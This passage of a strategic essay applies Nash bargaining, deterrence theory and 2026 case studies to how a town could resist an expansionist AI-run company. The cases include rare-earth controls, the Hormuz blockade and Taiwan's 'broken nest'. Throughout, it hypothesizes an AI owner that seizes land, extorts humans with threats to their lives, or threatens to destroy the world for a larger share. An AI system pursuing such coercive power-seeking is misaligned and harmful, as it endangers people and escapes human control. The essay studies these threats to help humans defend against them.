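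An engineered disease would remove much of the protection that people get from living far apart, because it spreads by itself. The closest equivalent against machines is software that copies itself from one computer to the next. But unlike deaths from a disease, an owner can reverse this damage by wiping the infected computers and restoring them from backups.

The humans also benefit in one way from machines being replaceable. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions that a threatener can show commitment by carrying out part of a threat. The town could disable one data center, leave the others alone and pay for repairs after a settlement. If the company killed a few residents, it could not undo the harm later.

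The table describes an owner close to a pure growth maximizer. Most real owners have more to lose than capital, which makes the two sides more alike.

### Assets that both sides need

Attacking some targets would hurt both sides. A hospital and a data center may draw power from the same grid, and a town's grain and a company's transformers may arrive through the same port. An AI owner that wrecked the grid or the port would damage its own business.

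How much a shared asset protects the humans depends on which side could manage longer without it. Hospitals and data centers both have backup generators, but usually only enough fuel for a few days. If the company builds its own power plant, it can survive a long grid failure that the town cannot. The plant also lets the company threaten the grid at less risk to itself, even though it looks purely defensive.

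Food shortages would hurt the two sides most unequally. World grain stocks usually cover only three or four months of consumption, and roughly half of the world's people depend on crops grown with synthetic fertilizer. Machines don't need food, but a famine would still hurt an AI owner as long as its repair crews, suppliers and customers are people. Automation would gradually reduce that dependence.

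### Nash's account of bargaining with threats

Unequal harm matters even if nobody carries out a threat, because it affects what the two sides agree to. The mathematician John Nash modeled this kind of bargaining in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which considers two parties whose interests are neither completely opposed nor identical and who can make enforceable agreements.

In the model, each side first commits to a threat it will carry out if they fail to agree. The two threats together determine each side's no-deal payoff. The sides then look for an agreement that is better for both.

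Nash had already proposed a rule for this second stage: choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their no-deal payoffs. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, explain that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must leave no possible gain unused and treat two sides in identical positions alike. Its result must not change when either side measures its payoffs on a different scale, or when options the sides would not have chosen are removed.

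The rule becomes very simple if payoffs are transferable, meaning that either side can give up some of its payoff and the other gains exactly the same amount. The product is then largest when both sides gain equally. If *S* is the largest total they can achieve together, and *N*ₒ and *N*ₕ are the no-deal payoffs of the owner and the humans, then:

Owner's payoff = *S*/2 + (*N*ₒ − *N*ₕ)/2

Humans' payoff = *S*/2 − (*N*ₒ − *N*ₕ)/2

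Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) point out in *Cooperative strategic games* that Nash noticed only the difference between the two sides' no-deal payoffs matters here. A side can therefore gain from a threat that would hurt both sides, if it would hurt the other side more.

Suppose each side would have 40 without a deal, and together they would have 100 with one. They split the extra 20 equally, so each ends up with 50.

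The owner now threatens to destroy the humans' 40 at a cost of 5 to itself. Without a deal, the owner would have 35 and the humans nothing. The difference is 35, so the owner gets 50 + 17.5 = 67.5 and the humans get 32.5. The owner gains 17.5 without destroying anything.

The humans respond by threatening to destroy 30 of the owner's payoff, again at a loss of 5 to the side making the threat. The no-deal payoffs fall to 5 for the owner and −5, worse than having nothing, for the humans. The difference is now only 10, so the owner gets 55 and the humans get 45. With the counter-threat, the humans recover 12.5 of the 17.5 they had lost, or about 71 percent.

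These are the agreements for every combination of threats, with the owner's payoff first:

| | Humans make no threat | Humans threaten the owner's capital |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner makes no threat** | 50 and 50 | 37.5 and 62.5 |
| **Owner threatens the humans** | 67.5 and 32.5 | 55 and 45 |

Each side does better by making its threat, whatever the other does. In general, a side that threatens to destroy *D* while losing *C* itself improves its payoff by (*D* − *C*)/2. The humans would need to be able to destroy 40 while losing 5 to get back to an even split.

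The formula also applies to shared assets. If losing the grid would do 30 units of harm to the humans and 20 to the owner, the owner gains 5 by threatening it, and the humans would lose 5 by making the same threat.

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) shows that solutions by Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten all agree for two players with transferable payoffs, so Nash's answer does not depend on the details of his approach. But the paper mostly discusses the solution as advice to an arbitrator who wants an efficient and fair outcome, and does not offer it as a description of how people bargain. The 55 and 45 are therefore a benchmark for comparing threats rather than a forecast.

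### Lives and machines in one unit

Kalai and Kalai assume transferable payoffs, meaning that players can put a money value on every outcome and pay each other at a one-to-one rate. This assumption works for two companies that disagree about a market, but it works badly when one side could lose factories and people on the other could lose their children.

Suppose the owner threatens people's lives, and the humans would count the loss as 200 rather than 40. Their no-deal payoff is then −160. If they make no counter-threat, the formula gives the owner 147.5 and the humans −47.5, but there is only 100 to divide, so the humans cannot give the owner that much. Even if they handed over everything they own, the owner would still have leverage, perhaps enough to demand their obedience as well.

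The owner's loss is just as hard to measure. In the worked example, the humans can destroy 30 of the owner's payoff, but the market price of the factories may be a poor estimate of that loss. If a patient owner expected to rebuild quickly, it might count the loss as only 3. A counter-threat that would lose the humans 5 if carried out would then be worse than none, since making it would reduce their payoff from 32.5 to 31.5.

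Kohlberg and Neyman suggest another way to read the payoffs, as each player's chance of winning a single prize that everyone wants. If the prize were control of the long-run future, a payoff of 45 would mean a 45 percent chance of getting it. This avoids putting a price on anything. But it fits only if neither side cares about anything else, and the humans would care about the deaths even if they won.

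Nash's product rule does not need a common unit, because rescaling either side's payoffs leaves the agreement unchanged. But it still requires numbers for how strongly each side likes or dislikes every outcome. The owner would have a reason to pretend it hardly minds losing factories, and the humans would find this hard to check.

### Binding threats

The model also assumes that both sides must carry out their threats if the talks fail. Kuhn and colleagues quote Nash's statement that the threatener must "be compelled to carry out his threat", since it would generally not want to do so otherwise. They describe the model as relying on an umpire to enforce commitments, but the town and the company have no umpire. After talks failed, the owner in the worked example would choose between keeping 40 and spending 5 to ruin the humans.

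*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, objects that dividing gains as this model does gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways to hurt their opponents. If someone finds a costless way to do harm that the victim would pay $1,000 to avoid, they could demand $500 for not using it.

Diffractor instead proposes basing the no-deal payoffs on what each side would actually choose if the talks failed, given what the other was doing. In the worked example, neither side would give up 5 just to hurt the other, so the no-deal payoffs return to 40 each and the split returns to 50 and 50. Diffractor presents this idea as unfinished, partly because a situation can have many such fallback outcomes and it is unclear how to choose among them.

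The proposal would protect the humans from an owner that threatens them only to get a better deal, but not from one that wants a larger share of the world's capital and could get it by attacking. That second owner's threat would pass Diffractor's test, while the humans' counter-threat might fail it.

One commenter on the post defends the original model on different grounds, arguing that players who can choose a policy in advance may do best by choosing to carry out their threats, even if they would rather not when the time comes. The commenter also suggests basing the no-deal payoffs on what happens when negotiations fail, but concedes that when an agreement prevents a conflict, nobody sees how that conflict would have turned out.

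Repeated dealings could make commitments easier to enforce. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce extend Nash's analysis to two players who face each other indefinitely and can sign contracts, and find that enforcement is much less of a problem in that setting. The town and the company might deal with each other for decades over water and power. But repetition helps less with a threat to kill most of the town, because the company could carry it out only once.

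Talks in the model always end in agreement, so the owner risks nothing by making a threat. This assumption probably understates the value of a counter-threat. In the earlier example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can destroy his $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself. If she always carries out the threat when Bob refuses, the threat is worth making only if she thinks the chance that he gives in is more than one in three.

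Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after an attack, Alice stands to lose $2,500 in all. She would then need to think Bob was at least 71 percent likely to give in.

The same reasoning applies to an owner who could have 50 by agreement but holds out for 67.5. Without a counter-threat, holding out is worthwhile only if the chance that the humans will yield is at least about 46 percent. With the counter-threat, the chance must be at least 72 percent. The humans' ability to hurt the owner might therefore prevent the demand altogether, which is better for them than bargaining it down.

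### A minority that threatens everything

In the worked example, both sides have a lot to lose. Suppose instead that an owner with only 1 percent of the world's resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half.

Nash's formula gives the owner exactly half of the total if it can commit itself to destroying everything. Suppose the total is 100, of which the owner has 1 and the humans have 99, and cooperating would add nothing. Without threats, each side keeps what it has. The owner's threat reduces both no-deal payoffs to zero, and because they are then equal, each side gets 50.

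The result is less extreme if the owner would lose more than its capital by carrying out the threat. For instance, an owner who counted its own death as a loss of 60 would get only 20. This is another reason a human owner may be less dangerous than a pure growth maximizer with the same weapon.

The formula treats the other 99 percent as a single player. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017), an earlier version of their 2021 paper, considers a "spoiler" who can reduce everyone's payoff to zero and faces many separate players. For every way the players could divide into two opposing groups, Kohlberg and Neyman calculate how far the spoiler's group could get ahead of the other, then average the results for groups of each size. When the spoiler's group already owns more than half of everything, it has no use for the threat.

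With 100 players who each own 1 percent, this method gives the spoiler 25.5 percent and leaves each of the others with about three quarters of what it had. The spoiler gets much less if it would also lose from carrying out the threat. If its loss would be half the damage to everyone else, its share falls to about 6 percent when there are many players.

This might suggest that humans should bargain separately. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a similar idea, that a victim might resist extortion better by splitting into several parties, but its author is not confident that this would work. If the parties did not unite to punish the threatener, it could extort them one at a time.

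Additional spoilers leave much less for everyone else. Kohlberg and Neyman calculate that two players who can each block everything would together get about 42 percent of the total, and that a large number of such players would get nearly all of it. Giving in to one owner with a doomsday weapon could therefore be ruinous if it encouraged others to build their own.

Threatening an AI owner's factories won't deter it if it can destroy everything and is committed to doing so, because the factories would be destroyed too. Humans could gain leverage only by threatening something the owner expected to keep, such as machines on another planet or a shelter for itself.

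Even against a smaller threat, a counter-threat does little if the owner has little capital to lose. Suppose the owner of the 1 percent threatens to destroy 40 of the humans' 99 and would lose nothing by doing so. Under the formula, its payoff is 21. If the humans threaten to destroy everything it has, its payoff falls only to 20.5. Threats against productive capital work best against owners who have a lot of it.

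Denial is much more effective in this case. If the attempt to destroy the world has a 10 percent chance of working, and failure leaves everyone as they were, the owner's payoff falls from 50 to 5.9. A promise to confiscate the owner's capital after a failed attempt lowers it further, to 5. With a 1 percent chance of success and no confiscation, the owner gets about 1.5, not much more than it started with.

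The humans can also refuse. They lose 49 if they meet the full demand, and 99 if they refuse and the owner carries out the threat. On expected payoff alone, they should refuse if they think the chance of the owner carrying it out is below about 49 percent. But they might reasonably give in to avoid a much smaller chance of extinction, and an owner who knew this would demand more.

The owner is less likely to go through with it if it expects to keep its 1 percent after backing down.

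## Can withholding supplies work better than destroying capital?

If the town makes something the company needs, it could slow the company's growth without destroying anything. Suppose the town owns the only refinery for the metals used in robot motor magnets. If it stops selling them, the company's robot factories will run until they run out of magnets and then stand idle. The robots they have already built will keep working.

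### How withholding differs from destruction

If the town stops selling magnets, the company's owner has a reason to settle, because the town can resume sales once the owner drops the demand for the valley. The owner could not get a burned factory back by making peace. The town can also increase the pressure gradually. It might demand more paperwork, delay some shipments or sell only enough magnets for repairs before it refuses to sell any.

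Withholding supplies is also often lawful, whereas bombing a neighbor's factory is a crime or an act of war. A private seller can normally choose its customers, and governments can restrict exports on security grounds, within limits set by trade treaties.

Withholding supplies can delay a company's growth as much as a devastating attack would. If the company's capital doubles every year and a missing part stops all growth for two and a half years, the company falls as far behind as if an attack had destroyed 82 percent of its capital. But it keeps the machines it has, including any weapons. Cutting off electricity or fuel would do more immediate harm, because the company's existing machines need them to run.

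The main weakness of withholding is that it gives the target time to find substitutes. If the company has enough magnets for six months and a new refinery takes three years to build, an embargo leaves it without magnets for two and a half years. If the town hints at an embargo a year in advance and the company starts building at once, the gap shrinks to a year and a half. Either way, the town permanently loses its leverage once the refinery opens.

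### The conditions for leverage

A supplier has leverage when the target has few other suppliers, cannot quickly find a substitute and would suffer from an embargo that the supplier itself can withstand.

Withholding supplies is harder when there are many suppliers, because others may fill the gap. If ten towns each made a tenth of the company's magnets, one town's refusal would raise the price a little and the other nine would profit. All ten would have to refuse together, and each would be tempted to sell secretly at the higher price.

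Substitution can mean finding another seller, using a different material, drawing on stocks or doing without. A target that needs only one of these to work is hard to coerce, because the supplier's leverage lasts only until the quickest option is ready.

An embargo often costs the supplier much less than it costs the buyer. If the town sells $10 million worth of magnets a year and the company needs them to build $1 billion worth of robots, an embargo could cost the company 100 times as much as it costs the town. However, the company can retaliate by refusing to sell to the town. If it makes the transformers for the town's hospital, the town may have to give in first.

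### China's rare-earth controls

In 2025 China met all three conditions. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the magnets in cars, robots and weapons. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 percent. Developing new supplies elsewhere would take years. China could easily afford to lose the sales, since the United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024.

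In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider American restrictions on chips. In April 2025, after President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China introduced export controls on seven rare earths. NDTV Profit's *China, US Still To Agree On Rare Earth Deal Weeks After Talks* explains that exporters needed approval for each shipment. This allowed officials to slow supplies without declaring an embargo. Shortages of rare-earth magnets soon put production of cars, consumer goods and robots at risk.

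On October 9 China announced much broader controls, which also covered the technology for mining and refining rare earths and making magnets. According to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025), the controls applied to any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value. Such a rule would make it harder for buyers to evade them through other countries. Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software.

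Three weeks later, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year truce. V. Alexander's *U.S. & China Trade Talks* (2025) and Fortune (2025) list most of the main concessions:

| United States | China |
|---|---|
| Halved a tariff linked to the drug fentanyl, to 10 percent | Suspended the October controls for a year |
| Dropped the threatened 100 percent tariff | Promised easier licenses for rare earths and other minerals |
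| Suspended a rule extending export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies | Suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony |
| Suspended port fees on Chinese-built ships | Suspended retaliatory tariffs and pledged to buy soybeans again |

Bloomberg's *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) concludes that the mineral controls helped make Washington back down. China left its April controls in place, which Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) interprets as a sign that it wanted to keep a valuable bargaining chip. Weeks after the truce, exporters were still waiting for the easier licenses.

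The truce was still in force in early December 2026, but in November the two sides had renewed it for only two months. China extended its suspension of the October controls to January 10, 2027, and its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to January 27. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that the general licensing rules and a separate ban on exports for American military use remained in effect. American officials complained that China had not fully kept its promises on rare earths.

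The controls did not stop the United States from taking new measures against China. Just before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, Washington tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips through data centers in other countries. China called this a breach of the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. A week after the summit, Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. The threat to withhold minerals seems to have worked best against measures that Washington could suspend without giving up much, and much less well against its wish to keep China behind in AI.

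The truce also gives buyers time to stockpile materials and look for other sources, as Tom's Hardware points out. China therefore has to use its leverage soon or let it weaken.

### Iran and the Strait of Hormuz

Iran, whose economy is about a hundredth the size of America's, tested a similar threat. After the United States and Israel attacked it on February 28, 2026, Iran used mines, warnings and attacks on ships to close most of the Strait of Hormuz, which lies between Iran and Oman. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passed through the strait.

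Most of the oil that Iran held back belonged to its neighbors, so this was a blockade rather than a refusal to sell. It also had a weaker legal basis than China's controls. The Atlantic Council's *The crisis in the Strait of Hormuz is a heavy blow* (2026) explains that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives ships a right of passage through straits, though neither Iran nor the United States has ratified it.

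At first Iran did well. The International Energy Agency's commentary *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) reports that oil flows through the Strait of Hormuz fell from about 20 million barrels a day to an average of 2.7 million from March to May. In early April one benchmark oil price reached a record $144 a barrel, more than double its prewar level. Iran let selected ships through, including its own tankers. AP's *Iran starts to formalize its chokehold on the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that loadings of Iran's tankers had barely changed by late March. Iran also charged tolls, which Financial Express' *Hormuz Toll Explained* puts at up to $2 million a ship.

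In June Iran won large promises in return for reopening the strait. *US releases official agreement with Iran* (Treene, Liptak and Salem) gives the text of a memorandum in which the United States agreed to lift its naval blockade of Iran, allow Iranian oil exports and make frozen Iranian funds available. A final deal would end sanctions and provide at least $300 billion for reconstruction. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to dilute its highly enriched uranium under a later deal. An American official said the agreement would allow the strait to open immediately, which suggests that the closure had given Iran bargaining power.

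The ceasefire collapsed in July, so Iran received little of this. But it moved a lot of oil out of the Gulf while the American blockade was on hold. Hindustan Times' *Iran's Oil Dollars Are Drying Up* reports that Iran had about 90 million barrels at sea beyond the blockade line when the blockade resumed in mid-July. By early September only 29 million were left, and no new Iranian crude had got through the blockade.

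The blockade was so damaging because Iran's exports depended on the same waters. Oil normally pays for about a third of the Iranian state budget. Khaleej Times' *Iran economy to shrink 9% in 2026-27* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, that Iran's economy will shrink by 9 percent in the year to March 2027. Inflation had reached 89 percent by October. The blockade did not cause all of this. The Iranian government estimated that six weeks of bombing had done $270 billion in damage, almost as much as the country's expected output for 2026.

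Meanwhile, the rest of the world found substitutes. Countries in the International Energy Agency (IEA) agreed to release 400 million barrels from emergency stocks. Saudi Arabia more than doubled its exports through a pipeline to the Red Sea, and China cut its crude imports by 40 percent between February and May. Some tankers crossed the strait with their tracking signals off. Financial Express' *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus* (2026) reports that by October, crude exports from the Gulf were back to 82 percent of their prewar volume, and the IEA expected world supply to exceed demand for the rest of the year.

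Substitution was quick partly because the pipelines and full storage tanks already existed, but it was expensive and incomplete. World oil use was on course to fall by 2.7 million barrels a day in 2026, partly because of high prices, and European diesel still cost 77 percent more than before the war. The substitutes were also vulnerable to attack. Hindustan Times' *U.S.-Iran Escalation to Delay Oil Flow Recovery Into Next Year, IEA Says* (2026) reports that exports through ports outside the strait fell from 7.8 million barrels a day in June to 5.5 million in August, after Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen attacked Red Sea shipping. Iran's side could prolong its leverage by attacking the alternatives, but that meant returning to destruction rather than just withholding supplies.

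By December the two blockades had produced a stalemate. Iran had failed to cause the global economic shock it hoped would force Washington to compromise, according to FBC News' *Iran faces toughest economic pressure yet from US measures*. The American blockade had done Iran much more harm, but it had not produced major concessions either. The IIF doubts that economic pressure alone will do so, partly because neither side trusts the other to keep a deal and both seem to think they gain by waiting. The ability to lift a blockade helps only if the target trusts the other side to lift it and not reimpose it.

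Hormuz suggests that the town could cause a lot of disruption despite its small economy, but might not be able to keep it up for long. The town would do better to withhold something it does not need to sell and that the company cannot block in return.

### Taiwan's chip plants and the "broken nest"

A supplier can withhold only what it controls, so a stronger customer may seize the source. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposes that Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, deter this by threatening to destroy its own most valuable factories if China invades.

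McKinney and Harris think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst told them China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. McKinney and Harris argue that if denial is failing, Taiwan and the United States should make conquest too damaging to China to be worthwhile.

McKinney and Harris mainly propose targeting the plants of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading maker of advanced chips. China produced only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, so losing TSMC would cripple its high-tech industries during a war. They suggest that an automatic mechanism could destroy the plants once an invasion was confirmed, while the United States and its allies offered refuge to the engineers. They cite the precedent of Sweden, which threatened to wreck its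 iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. They also want the United States to reassure China that it does not support Taiwanese independence, so that China's leaders are less likely to see restraint as losing Taiwan.

In the earlier formula, an attack is worth *pG* − *qL*. Under the broken nest strategy, destroying the chip plants would both reduce the prize, *G*, and add a loss, *L*. Suppose China has a 90 percent chance of success and values Taiwan at 100, including 40 for the chip plants. Suppose also that losing TSMC's chips would cost China's economy 70 whether or not the invasion succeeded. The threat then deters China only if it thinks the plants are at least 85 percent likely to be destroyed. This helps explain why McKinney and Harris want an automatic trigger.

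The figure is so high because China wants Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with chips. An owner who wanted only the factories would lose everything it wanted if they were destroyed, so a 56 percent chance of destruction would be enough to deter it. Self-destruction is a better defense against a growth maximizer than against a government with national ambitions, but it only works if the defender can destroy what the attacker wants. The company wants the town's valley for its water, which the town could not ruin without ruining its own supply.

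Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea of blowing up TSMC's plants. In 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told lawmakers that this was unnecessary because TSMC could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment such as ASML's lithography machines. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had already said that an invasion would leave the plants inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. In 2023, after an American congressman mentioned the idea of blowing up the plants, Taiwan's defense minister said that the armed forces would not tolerate it.

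The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's military needs advanced chips for its missiles, so destroying TSMC during a war could help China. It also argues that destroying TSMC could hurt Taiwan more than China, that the damage alone would not make it a deterrent, and that a chip embargo would be better. McKinney and Harris accept that their plan would be very expensive for Taiwan, but think a war between China and the United States would be far worse.

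If Chen and Liu are right, withholding supplies would achieve most of what destroying the plants would. China would hold the plants but lack the parts, chemicals and software needed to run them, and foreign suppliers could restart them if China withdrew. Withholding would be less final than destruction, though, because China's engineers could study the intact machines while they looked for substitutes.

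Remote disabling would make such withholding faster. According to May 2024 press reports citing unnamed sources, ASML assured Dutch officials that it could remotely shut down its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The most advanced machines also need frequent maintenance and spare parts from ASML. No detailed public account explains how the shutdown would work, how long it would last or whether skilled engineers could undo it. A supplier that can switch off its customers' machines has powerful leverage over them, but every customer then has a strong reason to find another supplier.

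### When the target can supply itself

The AI industry still depends on many suppliers. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, lists advanced chip plants, lithography machines, electricity and skilled workers among the limits on the industry's growth. Automation could loosen all of these limits, because robots can build mines and power plants and AI can work out suppliers' secret processes.

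An owner would probably become self-sufficient in power first, because once it has gas turbines, solar panels and batteries, it can run them on its own land. Minerals might come next. Most rare earths are fairly common in the earth's crust, and China's advantage lies mainly in refining, which other countries can learn. Advanced chips would probably take longest because they require the specialized machines described earlier, though press reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine that had not yet produced working chips.

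The town's leverage disappears once the company can find a substitute before its stocks run out. If automation cuts the time to build a magnet refinery from three years to one, and the company keeps a year's supply of magnets, an embargo does it almost no harm.

A farsighted growth maximizer would prepare for an embargo early. If capital doubles every year, a second refinery that cost 1 percent of the company's capital and added nothing to its output would delay growth by about five days, as would the stock of spare parts described earlier. An embargo that stopped growth for two and a half years would cause a delay more than 170 times as long, so the refinery is worth building if the chance of an embargo is above about 0.6 percent. The town could reduce the company's incentive to build it by selling cheaply and reliably, but every threat to stop selling would increase that incentive.

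Even with automated factories, an owner would still depend on some things it cannot manufacture, such as ore deposits, rivers and sea routes, although it may find others or learn to do without them. Controlling a scarce location could therefore give the town leverage for longer than controlling a manufactured part. But it also gives the company a reason to take the location by force, as with the valley.

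Equally good AI would help the town become self-sufficient too. The town could build desalination plants and store food, which would make it harder for the company to threaten. But a company can switch off its robots during a shortage, while people can survive only a few days without water.

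## Would human-centered principals carry out the threat?

If the company seized the valley, the town could still destroy some of the company's factories, but this would not bring back the water. Destroying them might also kill workers and provoke another attack. An owner who expects the town to hold back for these reasons has little to fear from its threat.

Any threat can raise doubts about whether it would be carried out. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, points out that a threat requires no sacrifice from the side making it if it works, but carrying it out after it fails does.

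### Making retaliation hard to avoid

The economist Thomas Schelling, who developed much of the theory of deterrence, proposed several ways around this problem. One is for the threatener to visibly give up the option of doing nothing. Slantchev's examples include Hernán Cortés, who beached his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat. The town could do something similar by depositing a bond that it would lose if it did nothing. If retaliating would cost it 150 and doing nothing would cost it 100, a bond of 60 would raise the cost of doing nothing to 160, making retaliation cheaper.

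The town could also put its drones under the control of people more willing to use them, such as the families who live in the valley. Some Cold War proposals would have given West Germany direct control of NATO nuclear weapons, because its threat to use them against invaders would be more believable than an American one. American troops in Europe were also meant to make a threat more believable. They were too few to stop the Soviet army, but an invasion would have killed so many of them that the United States could hardly have stayed out of the war.

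These commitments work only if the opponent sees them, believes them and cannot get around them. The company might get around them by taking a well, then a pumping station, then a road, with no single step seeming worth a war. The town also has to pay for a force strong enough to matter. Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, argues that military threats can be very effective but tend to be expensive, and that token forces are unlikely to work.

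### Threatening a risk

Schelling also suggested threatening a risk of disaster instead of a certainty. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) repeats his example of two mountain climbers tied together. One climber cannot credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge. Similarly, the town could keep armed drones near the company's factories for as long as the company held the valley. An accident or a misread signal might then start an attack that the town would never order. A 2 percent chance each day becomes about 45 percent over a month, and the company could end the risk by leaving.

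A modest chance of retaliation was sometimes enough to deter the owner in the earlier examples, but threatening a risk instead of a certainty does not always help much. Slantchev describes a case where a defender does not know whether its challenger is bluffing or determined to fight. The defender will threaten certain war only if it thinks the chance that the challenger is determined is below 80 percent. A bluffer backs down if the risk of war is above 80 percent, so the defender can threaten slightly less than certain war. Resistance is then worthwhile until the chance that the challenger is determined reaches about 83 percent, a gain of only three percentage points. Other payoffs would give different results.

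The town could also retaliate gradually, destroying one data center and sparing the rest. The owner would then still have something to protect by withdrawing, whereas destroying everything at once would leave the owner with no reason to hold back.

### Must the threat hurt the target more?

Slantchev uses a simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis to argue that a threat shouldn't be dismissed just because a fight would hurt the threatening side more. An owner might make this mistake about the town's threat. In the example, the United States blockades Cuba, and the Soviet Union can either back down and lose 2 or run the blockade. If it runs the blockade, the United States can either give way and lose 15 or fight, in which case the United States loses 10 and the Soviet Union loses 5.

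The United States would lose 10 in a war, twice as much as the Soviet Union, but it would still fight because it would lose 15 by not fighting. The Soviet Union therefore expects to lose 5 by running the blockade and only 2 by backing down, so it backs down. Each side compares its own options and has no reason to care which side would suffer more. Relative harm matters in Nash's bargaining formula because Nash assumed that both sides are bound to carry out their threats.

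Suppose the company values the valley at 60 and would lose 80 if the town retaliated. The town would lose 120 by retaliating but 150 by letting the seizure pass, because the company would probably demand more. The threat is then credible and large enough to deter the company, even though carrying it out would hurt the town more than the company. But it would be hard to convince the owner that the town would lose more by doing nothing.

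### Threats and counter-threats in the Gulf

The war between the United States and Iran tested limited retaliation in 2026. According to gCaptain's *Trump's New Warning to Iran*, President Trump announced on July 22 that the United States would destroy one bridge or power plant each time Iran fired on a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Colorado Politics' *Trump threatens to blow up one bridge or power plant* (2026) notes that this was more specific than his earlier threats of wider destruction. But American forces were already bombing bridges, so Iran could not be confident that holding its fire would save the rest.

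The United States and Israel then reportedly planned a much larger attack on Iranian power plants and refineries, which Trump called off on August 1. Iran had prepared to retaliate against energy facilities in Israel and several Gulf states, according to Financial Express' *Why Trump pulled back from new Iran strikes*. Saudi Arabia's crown prince urged Trump to end the war rather than expand it. Trump described the Gulf leaders' reasoning as "you don't know where these attacks lead" (Madhani and Magdy, 2026, *Trump says Gulf leaders' input weighed heavily in decision to hold off*). The next confirmed American strike on Iran came on August 30, according to The Indian Express' *US-Iran war* (2026).

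This is one of the clearer cases from 2026 in which a threat to productive capital seems to have helped prevent an attack. The threat may not have been decisive, since Trump was also worried about running down the region's stocks of air-defense missiles, according to a New York Times report cited by The Insider (2026).

The episode also shows how a coalition can struggle to carry out a threat. Much of Iran's retaliation would have fallen on America's partners, who disagreed about what to do. *Trump postpones Iran escalation following Gulf diplomatic pressure* (Güngör, 2026) cites a report that the United Arab Emirates had lobbied for more decisive action, although Trump named it among the countries that had urged him to wait. An owner facing several allied towns could likewise threaten the most exposed one and rely on it to restrain the others.

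In September the United States tried a narrower "tanker for tanker" policy. *US strikes 2 Iranian government tankers amid wider attacks* (Gökmen, 2026) reports that American drones hit the engine rooms of two Iranian tankers on September 1. *U.S. and Iran trade attacks on ships as fighting flares up again* (WYSO, 2026) reports that the United States struck three more four days later, after Iran fired two ballistic missiles at American warships. Losing the first two tankers had not stopped Iran from shooting at warships. An American official claimed that the September 1 operation had given merchant ships at least a month of lower risk, but the operation also hit about 100 other targets, including radar and missile launchers, so any improvement may have come from denial rather than punishment.

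### Shared systems and bystanders

A human-centered principal has reasons to hesitate that a growth maximizer lacks. If the town's hospital and the company's data centers use the same power grid, the owner may doubt that the town would attack the grid. The owner can make the town more reluctant by storing the hospital's records in its data centers or building a factory next to a school.

The town may therefore do better with a smaller threat that it would be willing to carry out. If the owner sees a 10 percent chance that the town would wreck the grid, and would lose 200 if it did, the owner's expected loss is 20. If the town instead threatens an isolated power plant worth 80, and the owner sees a 60 percent chance of losing it, the expected loss is 48.

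Automation removes part of the moral problem, because a factory run by robots may have nobody inside. But attacking the factory would still hurt people elsewhere who depend on what it makes. A town that cares about people in general has to count that harm too, even if those people have no part in the dispute.

### Data centers and the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict restricts threats against productive capital even more directly. It applies to wars between states and to organized armed groups, while ordinary criminal law would normally forbid a private company or town from sabotaging a rival. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that an attacker may target an object only if the object contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Neither economic damage nor pressure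 on the enemy to negotiate counts as a military advantage. This is a serious obstacle to deterrence by punishment, which depends on that kind of pressure.

The table applies these rules to assets that an expansionist owner might have in a war:

| Asset | Lawful target? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data center running AI that directs attacks | Probably | It supports military action now |
| Data center that trained that AI before the war | Not for that reason alone | Past use is not enough |
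| Factory making attack drones | Probably | It supplies the enemy's forces |
| Factory that could switch to making drones | Only with reliable evidence that it will | A mere possibility is not enough |
| Factory whose profits pay for the war | Disputed | The United States accepts this reason, but most states do not |
| Desalination plant | Almost never | People need the water to survive |

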